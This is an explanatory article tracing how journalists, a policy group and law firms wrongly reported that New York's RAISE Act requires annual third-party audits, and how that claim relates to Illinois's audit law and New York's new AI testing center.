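On 16 June 2025, four days after the legislature passed the B print, eWeek published *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* (Crouse, 2025), which listed five things the bill would require of large AI companies. Four were fair summaries of the B print: publishing safety reports, reporting incidents, putting safeguards in place and holding back models that created an unreasonable risk. The fifth was conducting third-party audits "to ensure compliance with the act", which the B print did not require. The article still listed the audits in June 2026.

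*New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary from the libertarian Reason Foundation, has more errors. It says the bill mandated "annual independent safety reviews" and required developers to make the results easily accessible to the public. The commentary is undated, but it treats the bill as awaiting Hochul's signature, and the B print was the current text for that whole period. The commentary also puts the threshold for a critical harm at 100 million people seriously hurt, when the bill set it at 100. Its main complaint is that the attorney general would have too much discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable, an argument that doesn't depend on the audits.

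Davis Wright Tremaine claimed in December 2025 that the RAISE Act required a yearly outside auditor, though neither the signed text nor the agreed revision required one at the time.

Another law firm, Kilpatrick Townsend & Stockton, gave more detail in a client alert the following month. *From Transparency to Oversight* said that the Act "requires an annual independent third-party audit" of compliance, with a redacted report for the public, and called this a "major point of divergence" from California's law.

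The mistake affected Kilpatrick's advice. The firm told companies to expect extra work on "audit readiness" and told businesses that use frontier models to expect developers to ask for audit-cooperation clauses in their contracts. A developer that followed this advice would have prepared for an audit that no New York law required, though some of the preparation, such as keeping good test records, might have been useful anyway.

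Kilpatrick hedged, warning that the coming chapter amendment might keep, change or remove the audit duty, and said that neither the governor's office nor the sponsors had clarified the point. Its caution was sensible but misdirected, because the signed bill had no audit duty for the amendment to remove.

The alert was still on the firm's website, uncorrected, in August 2026, about five months after the amendment became law. JD Supra, which republishes law firms' articles, also carried Kilpatrick's text, so a reader who found the claim in both places might have mistaken one firm's reading of the bill for two sources.

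These four accounts show that the mistake recurred in journalism, policy commentary and legal advice, but not how common it was. Measuring that would require a count of everything published on the Act, including the accounts that got it right.

### Commentators who had it right

The correct information was public within a week of the vote, when MultiState reported that recent amendments had removed the audits. thezvi read the passed bill that month and also found no audit requirement. MultiState had followed the bill through its amendments, and its update on the signed law was also correct on this point.

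The most direct correction is *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by Josephine Schwab, a research associate with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce. Schwab wrote that the 2026 text "is widely discussed as imposing independent oversight" on frontier developers but does not impose it. Schwab read the provision on third parties as a transparency requirement. On that reading, a developer satisfies the provision equally well whether it hires rigorous evaluators or box-ticking consultants.

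Schwab gave no examples of this wide discussion, so the post is weak evidence of how many people had made the mistake. "Independent oversight" is also a looser phrase than "yearly audit". It could reasonably describe the state office the Act creates, which can write rules for developers, even though the Act does not require a yearly audit.

Schwab wanted the legislature to add an outside assessment requirement and thought a compliance audit alone would not be enough. The post compares such an audit to a detective who checks only whether a suspect's alibi is internally consistent. Under Schwab's scheme, assessors would also repeat the developer's tests of what its models can do, try to defeat its safeguards and judge whether its framework was adequate. S10373, the pending verification bill, would require mainly the compliance check.

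The law firm Cooley wrongly said that the 2026 amendment removed the audits, but it described the resulting law correctly. In an alert about Illinois, it wrote that neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to undergo independent audits of their compliance programs.

### How an obsolete clause stayed in circulation

One documented cause is that the A print of S6953, which included the audit clause, was still available on the New York State Senate website on 15 January 2026, nearly four weeks after Hochul signed the B print. The B print was also harder to find than it should have been. One reader looking for it complained that the site's full-text download led to an earlier version. The page headings identified the print, but that only helps readers who know there was a later one.

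An official website therefore still showed the old clause after the bill had become law. We can only infer who read it there. The best clues are the other details in each mistaken account, because the fines and employee protections also changed between versions of the bill.

| Source | Details other than the audit | Texts they match |
|---|---|---|
| Crouse | Fines of up to $30 million | A and B prints |
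| Reason Foundation | Fines of $5 million to $15 million | March 2025 text, for a company at the $100 million threshold |
| Kilpatrick | Bill number A6453-A | Assembly A print |
| Kilpatrick | Court relief for whistleblowers | March 2025 text and A print |
| Kilpatrick | Fines of $1 million and $3 million, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | December 2025 agreement |

Kilpatrick is the clearest case because the firm named A6453-A as the bill that Hochul signed. It seems to have started from the A print and added what it knew of the December agreement, skipping the B print in between. The firm gave the Act's start date as 1 July 2027, which matches neither the signed text nor the agreement.

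The Reason Foundation's figures come from the March 2025 text, the only version that tied fines to computing costs. The foundation attributed them to "estimates", so it may have taken them from someone else's summary of the original bill.

It is harder to tell which draft Crouse's list came from. The A print is the only text with both an audit clause and a $30 million maximum fine, but Crouse may also have combined an old summary of the duties with the current penalties. These details can suggest which draft a claim came from, but not whether the writer read that draft or relied on someone who had.

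The fourteen weeks between Hochul's signature and the chapter amendment probably helped the claim persist, though they can't have started it, since eWeek's list dates from June. Lawyers knew then that the signed text was about to change. A lawyer who found an audit clause in an old print, but no mention of audits in the announcements, could have assumed that the amendment would remove it. Kilpatrick's hedge and Cooley's mistake about the 2026 amendment are both consistent with this reasoning. The sponsors introduced the amendment on 6 January, so the answer to Kilpatrick's question may have been public by the time the firm asked it.

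The sponsors' press release of 19 December 2025 may have added to the confusion. The release, posted on the New York State Senate's website, correctly gave the bill numbers as S6953B and A6453B, but much of it described the December agreement, including a new state office and $3 million fines that were in neither print. The release did not explain the discrepancy.

The release is also easy to misread. It says that developers must publish plans that describe how they handle several safety practices, including how they "use third parties to assess catastrophic risk potential". The next sentence says that developers must review their plans annually. A hurried reader who missed the word "describe" and ran the two sentences together would conclude that the law requires a yearly third-party review. This is only a guess at how the claim might have spread. Crouse and the Reason Foundation both wrote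 before the release existed, and Kilpatrick's account of the audit follows the old clause much more closely than it follows the release.

The word "assess" could have misled people in a similar way. In the enacted law, "assessed" refers to fees. But Kilpatrick wrote that the new office would "assess large frontier developers on an ongoing basis" and listed its power to charge fees separately, which makes "assess" sound like continuing inspection.

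### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois does require the audits that these commentators attributed to New York. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, enacted in 2026 as SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. According to Cooley, this requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or ninety days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer.

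The auditor will have to evaluate whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assess its internal controls and governance. The audit must identify any material departures from the act and make recommendations where appropriate. Auditors must have suitable expertise, be free of specified conflicts of interest, and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Within thirty days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also give the report to the Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency.

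Cooley expects these audits, unlike conventional compliance reviews, to involve difficult judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work. It warns developers that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practices.

Much of Illinois's audit requirement resembles the clause that New York deleted, including the ninety-day period for newly covered companies and the focus on internal controls. The Illinois law also closely resembles New York's final law, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents. A writer summarizing the state laws together could easily attribute the Illinois audit requirement to all of them.

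The New York and Illinois laws will probably cover many of the same companies. From 2028, a developer that operates in New York may truthfully say that state law requires it to have a yearly independent audit, but that requirement will come from the Illinois act, and the auditor will be checking compliance with that act.

New York's pending legislation could cause a similar mix-up. In November 2026 StateScoop reported that a second version of the state's AI safety legislation would "require independent audits". That fairly describes S10731, the RAISE Act 2.0, but a reader who misses the number, or that it is only a bill, could think its state-licensed examiners are part of the existing law.

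### New York's testing center

On 10 November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University. *New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) described the plan accurately in its headline, and Engadget's summary of the story added that the center would "check AI companies' work instead of taking their word". Someone who already believed the RAISE Act required independent audits could have read this as confirmation.

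The center is a research network of more than 80 scientists who will stay at their home institutions around the state, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1.com. They will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models, and develop tools and standards for other researchers and policymakers. Their computing power will come from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private program. Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, have given $30 million, and the State University of New York has invested an initial $25 million in research.

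It is unclear whether developers will have to cooperate with the center. The RAISE Act does not require them to submit models to it, and neither Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026) nor News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) mentions any other law that would compel them to take part. A Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) suggests a looser arrangement, in which Hochul's office "hopes" that the center's researchers will scrutinize the safety frameworks the Act requires.

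The researchers could, without anyone's permission, read the frameworks that developers have to publish, though developers may redact some parts. They could probably also test released models through the same paid access as other customers. To examine unreleased models or internal records, they would need the developer's consent or legal authority that the RAISE Act doesn't give them.

The state opened its registration portal for large frontier developers on the day it launched the center, and reporters covered the two together. News 12 described the center's testing, then the portal, then the civil penalties for companies that fail to comply. Those penalties apply to breaches of duties under the Act, such as registering and reporting incidents. The Act does not list refusing to let the center test a model as a violation.

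The center's testing would be an assessment of models even if the state made it compulsory. It would be closer to an audit if officials also asked the researchers to check whether developers were following their own frameworks. FingerLakes1.com reports that the center will work with DIGIT at the state's request. According to News 12, Hochul said at the launch that she would propose further AI safety legislation in the coming weeks.
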